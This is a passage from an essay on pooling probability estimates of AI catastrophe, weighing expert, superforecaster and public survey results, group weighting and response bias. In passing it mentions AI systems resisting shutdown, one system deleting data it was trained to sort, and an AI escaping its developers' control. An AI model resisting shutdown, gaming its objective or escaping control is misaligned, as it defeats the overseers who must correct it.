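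Experts can also include a judgement about what risk is acceptable in what looks like an estimate of the risk's size. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, which some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Odds that scientists had given for an earlier collider had caused a public row, and CERN avoided giving any. Instead, a paper by the physicists Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". That wording implies that any risk is too small to matter. But whether a risk matters depends partly on how much people value the experiment, and physicists probably value it more than most.

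The collider case also supports the other side of the argument. If CERN had published a probability, the public could have decided for itself whether the experiment was worth the risk. The obvious remedy for a hidden value judgement is to state the probability separately, as the division of labour requires. But scientists sometimes calculate an upper limit on a risk, and if they publish it, the public may mistake it for an estimate of the risk itself.

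Deciding whom to trust is harder to separate from the estimate. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), argued that people with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge well whom to trust. They can check whether someone has relevant credentials, a history of dishonesty or a conflict of interest, whether that person responds to criticism from other experts, and whether most experts agree. Her main example was climate change, where someone who makes these checks will find that the great majority of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet.

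The tests work less well for AI catastrophe. There is no consensus, with medians of 5% among machine learning researchers and 25% at the summit on existential risk. Which credentials are relevant depends on whether the subject is AI, AI safety or forecasting. Conflicts of interest are easy to find but hard to interpret, since an employee of an AI company could be warning of extinction to make the product sound impressive, or dismissing the danger to protect sales. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Anderson had this sort of judgement in mind, but it covers only whether the experts are honest, and their estimates could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

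Despite these difficulties, the public could still have a large role, starting before anyone collects probability estimates. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss it, could decide which outcomes the question should cover and by what date, and how much risk would be worth taking for what benefit. Members such as electricians and nurses could also explain what they know. An organiser could publish the public's estimates alongside the pooled figure without including them in it, so that a badly worded survey question couldn't distort that figure.

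An assembly might even choose the rules for picking the experts. It would have to do so before seeing the experts' answers. If its members already knew that the specialists at the summit said 25% and the superforecasters 1%, they would in effect be voting on the number.

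## The case for publishing no pooled figure

Machine learning researchers, risk specialists, forecasters and the public all give probabilities of AI catastrophe whose accuracy nobody can check in time. Some critics conclude that organisers shouldn't produce a pooled figure at all. The stronger version of this view is that no group's probabilities are worth pooling. Critics who hold the weaker version accept the probabilities but want organisers to publish each group's figure separately, because a single number hides how far apart the groups are.

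### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known argument against these numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They are mainly concerned with government. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes the public the same kind of explanation, and that nobody can give one for human extinction from AI.

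An insurer can explain a driver's premium by pointing to the accident records of similar drivers, who are the reference class. Even unusual political events have a loose reference class. Tetlock pointed out that before any country had left the euro, forecasters could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that such a count would give a very low probability of extinction, but only for today's technology.

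A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the asteroid data eventually outweigh a person's initial opinion. No agreed theory lets data do this for AI catastrophe, so two people can watch the same events for years and keep very different estimates.

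That leaves personal judgement. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. The participants' written explanations didn't rely on quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with this kind of speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

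Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that even a good track record is a weak reason to trust someone's hunches about rare events. Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

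The figure of a trillion forecasts depends heavily on the set-up. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, so roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. If all the questions are about risks below 1%, about a thousand are enough. G's fault can therefore be detected in principle, although the essay calls it "empirically undetectable". But the XPT had 59 questions, and few of the events forecasters usually predict have probabilities below 1%, so in practice nobody has a record that would reveal a fault like G's.

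Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions are milder than their title. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, and they praise the XPT for explaining its methods and evidence. They also want more forecasts of AI's economic effects and other milestones, where people can build a relevant record. Their harshest criticism is of surveys that present researchers' aggregate numbers with no reasoning behind them, which they call "misinformative".

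### What the critics have said since

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did. They didn't try to quantify probabilities. They recommended that governments prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI and prepare for catastrophes through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives examples, such as improving the screening of synthetic biology orders and helping hospitals and power grids find security flaws. These measures would be useful even if attackers didn't use AI, so a government can justify them without a p(doom).

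Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, whether AI can automate AI research. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and want early warning of its effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models. They have always objected to extinction forecasts for lack of evidence. By November 2026 they were collecting some of the missing evidence, and the results could eventually weaken their objection.

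Other critics reject the numbers more completely. After Hubinger's post in September 2026, Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and said that combining such numbers just turns many baseless numbers into one. Gold contrasted AI with COVID, where epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to draw on, and asked AI company staff to warn people without numbers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a p(doom) of 30% can't be wrong, because it is compatible with both survival and extinction. On this view, averaging doesn't help, because nobody faces consequences for a bad average either.

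A single forecast of a 30% chance of rain can't be wrong in that sense either. Weather forecasters earn trust because they make thousands of forecasts, so this objection repeats the one about the missing track record.

"Baseless" is also too strong. Someone who says 30% because they expect AI systems to resist being switched off should lower that figure if researchers find a reliable way to prevent such resistance. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024), a law professor's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists evidence for each step towards extinction. AI already beats people at chess and Go, one system trained to sort data quickly deleted the data instead, and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species at least a hundredfold. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results.

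Splitting the estimate into steps gives critics something specific to argue with, but it doesn't narrow the answer much. If there are three steps, and a reasonable person could give each a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product can be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Credences about AI catastrophe therefore respond to evidence, but only loosely. Some barely have a basis. The public's estimates, for example, fell by a factor of several hundred thousand when the question was reworded.

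### Publishing the groups side by side

If everyone in two equally weighted groups says 5%, the linear pool is 5%. It is also 5% if one group says 0.1% and the other says 9.9%. A legislator should treat these situations differently, because when the groups disagree this much, it may be well worth paying for research into which is right. Someone who sees only the pooled figure won't know that the groups disagree.

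The XPT report gives separate medians for superforecasters and for different kinds of expert, along with the arguments they made. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the aim was to say "Experts think this; accurate forecasters think this." Both groups might be wrong, but a reader could then explain why they were more or less worried than either. Karger compared this to surveys of professional economic forecasters, which have tracked expectations about inflation and growth since the 1960s. Even Shendruk, who thinks the numbers are hunches, charts the XPT answers with a range and a median for each group.

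LEAP also reports its groups separately on some questions. On the smaller AI disaster, an equal-weight average of the three groups' medians would be 56%, which wouldn't show that the superforecasters were the most worried. But LEAP's summary on AI catastrophe covers only the experts, so it leaves out the comparison with other groups that a reader would most want to make.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried and sceptical participants shows how much information pooling can lose. The worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Pooling these with equal weights gives 10% by the linear pool and 1.7% by the geometric mean of odds, and neither figure is close to either group's view. The separate answers are much more informative. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 (88% among the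 worried and 90% among the sceptics). Their thousand-year estimates were also fairly close, so much of their disagreement was about how soon things might go wrong. A legislator could reasonably infer that both groups might support some of the same precautions but disagree about how urgent they are.

Side-by-side reporting still involves pooling, because each group's median is a pooled figure. The XPT's 3% for AI experts leaves out the range from 0.25% to 12%. Anyone who objects that pooling hides disagreement should also want to see the spread within each group and the reasons people gave.

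Those reasons may matter more than the number. Harford describes a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, they could have failed to foresee laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a legislator who knew that the risk was exactly 5% wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered disease or for an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

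### The reply from unavoidable decisions

The main reply to the stronger version is that governments have to make decisions about AI anyway. A legislature that rejects a safety law is acting as though the risk is too small to justify it, and waiting for better evidence is also a choice. Karger says that congressional hearings on AI tend to assume the risk is large enough to matter, but that people seldom state the probability they're starting from. A lack of past cases is no reason to assume safety either. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives the example of astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, where nobody would have a base rate for what happens next.

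This reply is right, but a decision usually implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold. Suppose a government values each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million and ignores future generations. Extinction would then be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and a measure that costs $80 billion would be worth taking if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000. If the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, the government needs to know only that the risk is above 1 in 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% is nearly forty times that, and the experts' figures are higher still, so a pooled figure would not change the decision.

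The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons similarly in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't know how worried to be. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he writes, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This argument assumes the risk is at least 0.1%, but it doesn't require a p(doom).

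Expensive measures are harder to judge. Suppose a long halt to AI development would cost $80 trillion and remove half the risk. By the same arithmetic, the halt is worth doing only if the risk is above 2%. In the XPT, the AI experts' median of 3% is above that threshold and the superforecasters' median is below it. An equal-weight linear pool of the two medians gives 1.7%, so the halt is not worth doing. If the experts get two thirds of the weight, the pool gives 2.1%, and the halt is worth doing. A pooled figure therefore has the most influence when the groups fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which is also when it depends most on the organiser's choice of weights.

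One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policy decision depends on how much the policy would change the risk. A person's p(doom) already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. Someone may give a low figure because they expect strict regulation, so it would be a mistake to quote that figure as a reason not to regulate.

Critics of p(doom) say governments can manage without it. *Not Even Wrong* points out that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability of the next pandemic, and that institutions can spread their money over several approaches, start with cheap and reversible measures, and require visible results before spending more. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. This is good advice for choosing among modest measures, but they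 also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. Commenting on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Their more defensible reason is political. They think people who want the state to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof, and shouldn't rely on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle would rule out many existing laws. When a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, he thinks governments should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, a rule called maximin. But deciding which risks are trivial, or how much proof is enough, requires at least a rough probability.

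### Leaving readers to pick a figure

Without an official pooled figure, a campaigner for strict regulation can quote the 25% from the summit on existential risk, and an opponent can quote the superforecasters' 0.38%. People already choose figures this way. Tokson writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, a majority did so on only one of the three versions of the question, by 51% to 49%.

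A pooled figure wouldn't stop people from quoting selectively. A campaigner could still quote only the specialists, or commission a pool that gave them more weight. Pooling also lets the organiser, rather than the reader, decide how much weight each group gets, and few readers will check those weights. If the separate figures appear in one table, anyone who checks a quotation can see what the speaker left out. Newspapers and busy legislators will often take one number from the table, but they could quote the lowest and highest medians almost as briefly.

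The stronger version fails because some decisions are unavoidable. A government that ignored every group's credences would still have to judge whether the risk was above 1 in 10,000 or above 2%, and it would have less information to go on. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower point still holds. An unexplained average is a poor justification for a costly restriction, and an equally poor one for doing nothing. The weaker version holds up against both replies, but it doesn't require a ban on pooling. An organiser can print a pooled figure below the separate ones, as long as they also give the weights and say how much the figure changes when the weights change.

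## How far the choice of group settles the number

Changing the weights moves a pooled estimate more when the groups' estimates are further apart. The main results so far for AI catastrophe follow.

| Who answered | Year | Event | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 80 | 0.38% | – |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | some of 89 | 3% | – |
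| College graduates | c. 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 912 | 2% | – |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die) | 2100 | 80 | 2.13% | – |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | some of 89 | 12% | – |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 339 | 5% | – |
| Leading AI models | 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 4 | 12.3% | – |
| ESPAI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
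| ESPAI researchers | 2023 | The same | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| ESPAI researchers | 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, if companies are largely unimpeded | None | 89 | 50% | 50.5% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34.1% |
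| Group worried about AI | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | 2100 | 11 | 20% | – |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | The same | 2100 | 11 | 0.12% | – |
| Bensinger's AI risk researchers | 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI defied its deployers' intentions | None | 44 | 30% | about 40% |

The respondent numbers for the XPT and LEAP are panel sizes, and some members may have skipped the question. A dash means the organisers' summary gives only a median.

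Few of these figures are directly comparable. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts answered identical questions over the same four months, so the main difference between them is who they were. The worried and sceptical groups also answered the same question, but the Forecasting Research Institute picked them for their opposing views, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% mostly reflects how they were selected. The college graduates forecast the same event as the XPT's participants, but in an online survey instead of a long tournament.

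The three ESPAI results are comparable with one another because the organisers assigned the wordings at random, so they measure the effect of wording within one kind of group. LEAP's experts and the AI models answered similar questions a few months apart. LEAP's experts and the XPT's answered almost four years apart, but the gap between their medians is still a reason not to treat "the experts" as a precise description of a group.

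### Changing the group and changing the formula

Replacing superforecasters with AI experts multiplies the median by about 8 on the XPT's extinction question and by 5.6 on its catastrophe question.

Changing the formula from the median to the mean usually affects the pooled estimate less than changing the group does. In the data from Grace and colleagues, the mean is 3.2 times the median for the general extinction question, 2.9 times for the version with a 100-year limit and 1.9 times for the version about control. The mean is 1.4 times the median in the summit survey, and the two are almost equal for the Harvard audience.

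The formula also matters less when an organiser pools the two XPT medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 1.7% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.1%, a factor of 1.6 apart. Both rules always give an answer between the two medians, so the choice of medians sets the range of possible results.

The factor of 8 isn't a fixed property of the two groups, though. It depends heavily on the deadline and on what respondents assume about AI progress:

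| XPT question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The ratio of 35 for 2030 reflects a gap of only a third of a percentage point, while the gap for 2100 is almost ten points. The answers that assume AGI are less reliable because they come from a survey of 78 superforecasters and 23 experts at the end of the tournament. Still, when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive and looked more than a century ahead, their estimates differed by little more than a factor of two. A legislator who cares about that longer period has less reason to worry about which group to ask.

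The gap between the worried and sceptical groups also depended on the question. The worried group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptical group's for existential catastrophe by 2100, but 32 times (32% against 1%) for an event that kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The gap almost disappeared on the question about the next thousand years.

Comparing medians also hides how much the members of a group disagree. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put extinction at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median. The middle half of the experts' answers covered a 48-fold range, much wider than the eightfold gap between the two medians. Similarly, Murphy and colleagues found that in LEAP's early surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted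 for the rest. So even after an organiser decides to ask AI experts, the choice of which experts to ask could plausibly change the median as much as replacing them with superforecasters would.

### From 0.38% to 25%

The summit's 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the XPT supports attributing only part of that difference to the choice of group. Its AI experts answered the same question as the superforecasters and gave 3%, which accounts for a factor of 8. The increase from 3% to 25% is another factor of 8, but it can't be credited to the choice of group alone because nearly everything else differs between those two estimates as well.

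The summit attendees are different people from the XPT's AI experts, and they answered more than three years later, after the release of ChatGPT. Their question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, from any cause. One attendee wrote that full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. An XPT participant with the same beliefs could have given a low answer to a question about AI killing nearly everyone.

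Even when two surveys use almost the same wording, their medians can differ for reasons other than who answered. Kestin and Soares adapted ESPAI's general question for their Harvard audience, whose median before the event was ten times the researchers'. They list several possible reasons for the gap besides the audience's interest in the subject. They had told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which should raise the estimates. People chose among seven ranges, such as "40–60%", instead of typing a number. More than two years of AI progress also separated the surveys. We can't tell from the two medians how much each of these contributed.

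The audience's answers also changed during the evening. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more partly because the answer ranges were wide, and it can only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. But the same people had still become more worried. Asking a group the same question before and after a conference could therefore produce different figures.

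A much better comparison would put the same question to researchers, specialists and superforecasters, in the same format and the same month. It would show how much the groups differed, though not why. LEAP already makes this comparison on some questions.

### Counting heads or counting groups

The earlier illustration pooled 1,321 ESPAI researchers with 59 summit attendees. The mean was 17% when each person had equal weight and about 25% when each group did.

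Counting each person once gives the researchers 96% of the total weight here, because AI Impacts had thousands of email addresses and the summit was a small meeting. This method looks neutral, but it weights each group by its sample size, so nobody has to argue that researchers deserve that much influence.

In the 2022 wave of ESPAI, 149 researchers answered the same general question, with a mean of 15.7%. Pooling them with the summit attendees, with one vote per person, gives 21%. Using the 2023 sample instead gives 17%, even though the researchers' mean was slightly higher that year, only because the survey put the question to about nine times as many people. If each group has equal weight, the pooled figure is 25% with either sample.

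A median of all 1,380 individual answers would give the specialists even less influence. About 47% of the ESPAI researchers answered 10% or more. Even if every summit attendee had answered 99%, fewer than half of all respondents would have answered 10% or more, so the median would have stayed below 10%.

The alternative is two-stage pooling. The organiser first combines the answers within each group, then combines the groups' figures. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the groups' figures, and W₁, W₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, a linear pool of k groups is

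P = W₁m₁ + W₂m₂ + … + Wₖmₖ

When m is the simple mean of a group's probabilities, each member's weight is W divided by the size of the group. Averaging all respondents equally is the special case in which each group's W is its share of all respondents. The calculation always uses group weights, so if the organiser doesn't choose them, they are set by how many people the recruiters brought in from each group.

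Grace and colleagues didn't know which of their two formats for timing questions was more accurate, so they gave each the same weight. That is reasonable, and the same reasoning applies to groups of people if an organiser has no idea which group is more accurate.

Equal group weights have their own weakness, which is that the pooled figure depends on how the organiser draws the group boundaries, even if nobody's estimate changes. Suppose the organiser splits the researchers into academics and industry staff, and both halves have a mean of 16.2%. Each of the three groups now has a third of the weight, and the pooled figure drops from 25% to 22%. If the organiser instead splits the specialists into technical and policy people, and both halves have a mean of 34.1%, the figure rises from 25% to 28%.

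The Forecasting Research Institute had to make this kind of decision about AI models. Its dashboard takes the four highest-scoring eligible models on a capabilities index, with no more than one from each model family, and publishes the unweighted median of their forecasts. The limit prevents several versions of one model from filling the panel, but the panel still included two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. If the institute had treated each company as a family, half the panel would have been different, and the median of 12.3% might have changed too.

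There is a statistical argument for giving large and small groups similar weights, because members of a group tend to share errors. If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, a group of n people reduces error only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people would. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,321 researchers are worth about 5.0 independent people and the 59 attendees about 4.7. Weighting the groups by those numbers gives a pooled mean of 25%, nearly the same as counting each group once. The extra 1,262 researchers add almost nothing.

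But the summit attendees come from a narrower circle, so their errors may be more closely related. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their estimates carry only about as much information as those of two independent people, and the pooled figure falls to 21%. Nobody has measured either correlation for AI catastrophe. The formula also assumes that neither group is wrong on average and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. The formula is a good reason to reject a simple head count, but it can't supply exact weights.

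The organiser therefore has to decide, and should at least make the decision easy for readers to undo. With two groups and a linear pool, this takes one extra sentence. In this example, moving ten percentage points of weight from the researchers to the specialists adds 1.8 percentage points to the pooled figure. A reader who would give the specialists a fifth of the weight can work out that the pooled figure becomes about 20%.

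Two-stage pooling still requires a choice of formula. If the organiser averages the two groups' medians instead of their means, the pooled figure is 15% instead of 25%. In this case, that choice matters slightly more than whether each person or each group gets equal weight.

### Where the group matters less

On some questions about AI, it makes little difference whether an organiser asks experts or superforecasters. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave AI a 35% chance of being a technology of the century by 2040, comparable to electricity, and superforecasters gave it 34%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups also nearly agreed on the chance of an even larger impact, though the public expected less. A few weeks later, the median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system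 on safety grounds by 2030.

Researchers and the public can also agree, even on a question that is very hard to check. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both groups when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. Among people asked to name a year, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups, and the study found no significant difference between the groups' forecasts overall. They did differ on whether AI systems already had such experience, with a median probability of 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. Pooled estimates of catastrophe are often that small, and at that size a gap of four percentage points can be a fivefold difference.

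How the event is defined can matter more than who is in the group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on risk, LEAP's experts gave the smaller AI disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) a 62% chance by 2050 and AI catastrophe a 2% chance. The same experts' two estimates differ by a factor of 31, while the most and least worried of LEAP's three groups differed by a factor of two on the smaller event.

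Differences in definition can also make two groups look further apart than they are. The experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI* gave most of the risks they considered more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while LEAP's experts gave AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by that date. But the first study's definition of catastrophe included losses of $100 billion. LEAP's experts also considered a smaller event, which they gave a 62% chance of happening by 2050. If it did, they thought there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, so the two panels may not disagree much about harms of that size.

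The small differences in wording between ESPAI's three versions moved the answer less than switching between the XPT's groups did. But rewording the survey of college graduates to include a list of rare events changed their median far more than any switch between groups has.

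## Who ends up in each group, and who answers

In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. This may be because the experts knew more about AI, or because a selection effect put worried people in one group and unworried people in the other. Karger raised both possibilities with 80,000 Hours, saying that superforecasters might not know enough about the subject and that experts might be biased.

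A person's credence counts in a pooled estimate only if they choose a certain career, receive an invitation, accept it and stay to the end. Opinions about AI can influence each of these steps.

### Choosing a career

Worried people are more likely to take up AI safety, so specialists would give higher estimates than other people even if they learned nothing from their work.

Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people think about AI risk, and 900 conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 1% while 100 conclude that it is 20%. Half of the worried people then go to work on AI safety, along with one in a hundred of the others. The specialists are now 50 people who say 20% and 9 who say 1%, so their median is 20%. The median among the other 941 people is 1%. The medians differ by a factor of 20, although neither group knows more than the other.

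Defenders of the specialists reply that this also affects forecasters. A forecaster who came to think the risk was high may have left general forecasting for AI safety, leaving the less worried ones behind. That is a fair point, but it probably matters much less, because losing a few members hardly changes a large group. About three quarters of the XPT's 80 superforecasters put extinction from AI at 1% or less. To raise their median above 1%, an organiser would have to add back more than 40 worried people. It's hard to believe that so many left, especially since forecasting is usually part-time and can be combined with a job in AI safety.

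There is little direct evidence of how strong the filter is among specialists, because nobody seems to have recorded people's estimates before they chose the field. Grace and colleagues report that the XPT's nuclear and biological risk experts gave extinction from AI a median probability of 2%, over five times the superforecasters' figure. Those experts presumably didn't choose their careers out of fear of AI, so a career filter specific to AI can't fully explain high estimates, though people who study any kind of catastrophe may be more inclined to expect one.

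The choice to become a machine learning researcher could be linked to either higher or lower estimates of the risk. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the ESPAI results, Joshua Blake pointed out that people who become AI researchers tend to think AI is promising. They may therefore expect powerful systems sooner, which could raise their estimates of the risk. Kestin and Soares suggest career choice could also lower researchers' estimates, presumably because someone who expects AI to destroy humanity is less likely to want to build it.

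### Who gets invited

In spring 2022, the XPT's organisers advertised for participants on the effective altruism movement's online forum. Interested readers filled in a form that included questions about their views on existential risk. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The difference in meetup attendance could explain almost none of the gap between the two groups' estimates, or almost all of it. If every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, the non-attendees would be the lowest 58% of the group, and their median would be the whole group's 29th percentile. The AI experts' 25th percentile was 0.25%, so the non-attendees' median could be close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. If attendance were unrelated to people's estimates, the non-attendees'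 median would still be about 3%. This calculation is rough because the 42% attendance figure includes experts from other fields. Comparing the forecasts of experts who had and hadn't attended would narrow the range a lot.

Effective altruists fund and discuss much of the work on existential risk, so people who study the subject have professional reasons to attend their meetups. Even a large difference between the estimates of attendees and non-attendees therefore wouldn't prove that the meetups had biased anyone.

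When an invitation is open, interest in the subject has even more influence on who takes part. Kestin and Soares' Harvard event is an extreme case. The hosts publicised the talk mainly to Harvard's arts and sciences community and a bookshop's mailing list, and about 180 people chose to attend. The 89 who answered both surveys had a median estimate in the 40–60% band before the talk.

Those 89 people were 49% of the audience, a response rate more than three times ESPAI's. But most of the selection happened when people decided to attend, so the high response rate is very weak evidence that they represent anyone outside the audience.

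One of the Harvard questions, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, allows a better comparison because other surveys had used exactly the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI had advanced since those surveys, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but self-selection probably explains a large part of the difference. Greater knowledge doesn't seem to be the reason, since people who had heard little about AI risk arrived with much the same estimates as people who had heard a great deal.

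### Who answers

ESPAI's organisers invited every author they could find, so interest in the subject could affect who replied but not who was invited. Of the 18,459 working email addresses, 15% produced a response. AI Impacts defends this as normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to over 20,000 people was about 10%. A forum commenter called lilly objected that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60%. ESPAI's response rate was about normal for such surveys, but such surveys usually leave a lot of room for bias.

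Because ESPAI's invitation was vague, it was harder for people to decline the survey based on its questions. The invitation linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, and previous results had received a lot of publicity, so some recipients must have guessed that extinction would come up. But when Katja Grace tried different logos in 2022, including that of MIRI, an unusually pessimistic nonprofit, the response rates were all 8% or 9% before reminders. She warns that this wasn't a careful experiment.

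Some people refuse to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did, but a few people wrote to the organisers to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received an invitation.

Neither kind of person seems common enough to change the result much. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, and extinction didn't come up until the third page. In 2024 the organisers asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only twelve replied, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts doubts that as many as 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. If 10% did, and all of them would have answered below 5%, they would make up 8.5% of the researchers contacted. The true median would then be about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5%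 according to AI Impacts.

The organisers also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't, using public information about gender, region, career stage, citations and employer. Industry researchers' share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents, and for women the figure was 66%. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

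This comparison can't show whether worried people were more likely to respond, because nobody knows what the non-respondents believe. It could reveal that bias indirectly if worried and unworried researchers differed in citations or employer, but they hardly do. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate, so a shortage of industry researchers doesn't indicate a shortage of sceptics. Checking public signs of belief, such as whether people had signed the 2023 open letters about AI risk, would be more informative.

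O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a response rate of about 4%. AI Impacts, which runs the competing ESPAI survey, adds that the team doesn't appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. The low response rate is a good reason to be at least as cautious about the finding that 3.4% of answers were about existential risk as about ESPAI's 5%.

### How far non-response could move the result

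Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI alignment researcher, tried to estimate the effect of response bias on ESPAI. He started from the roughly 40% of respondents who gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance, and asked what would follow if such people were more likely to respond.

Let s be the share of respondents who give at least 10%, and let r be how many times as likely they are to respond as everyone else. The true share, t, is

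t = s / (s + r(1 − s))

With s at 40% and an overall response rate of 15%, the results are:

| r | Response rate of people who say 10% or more | Response rate of others | True share saying 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 13% | 31% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
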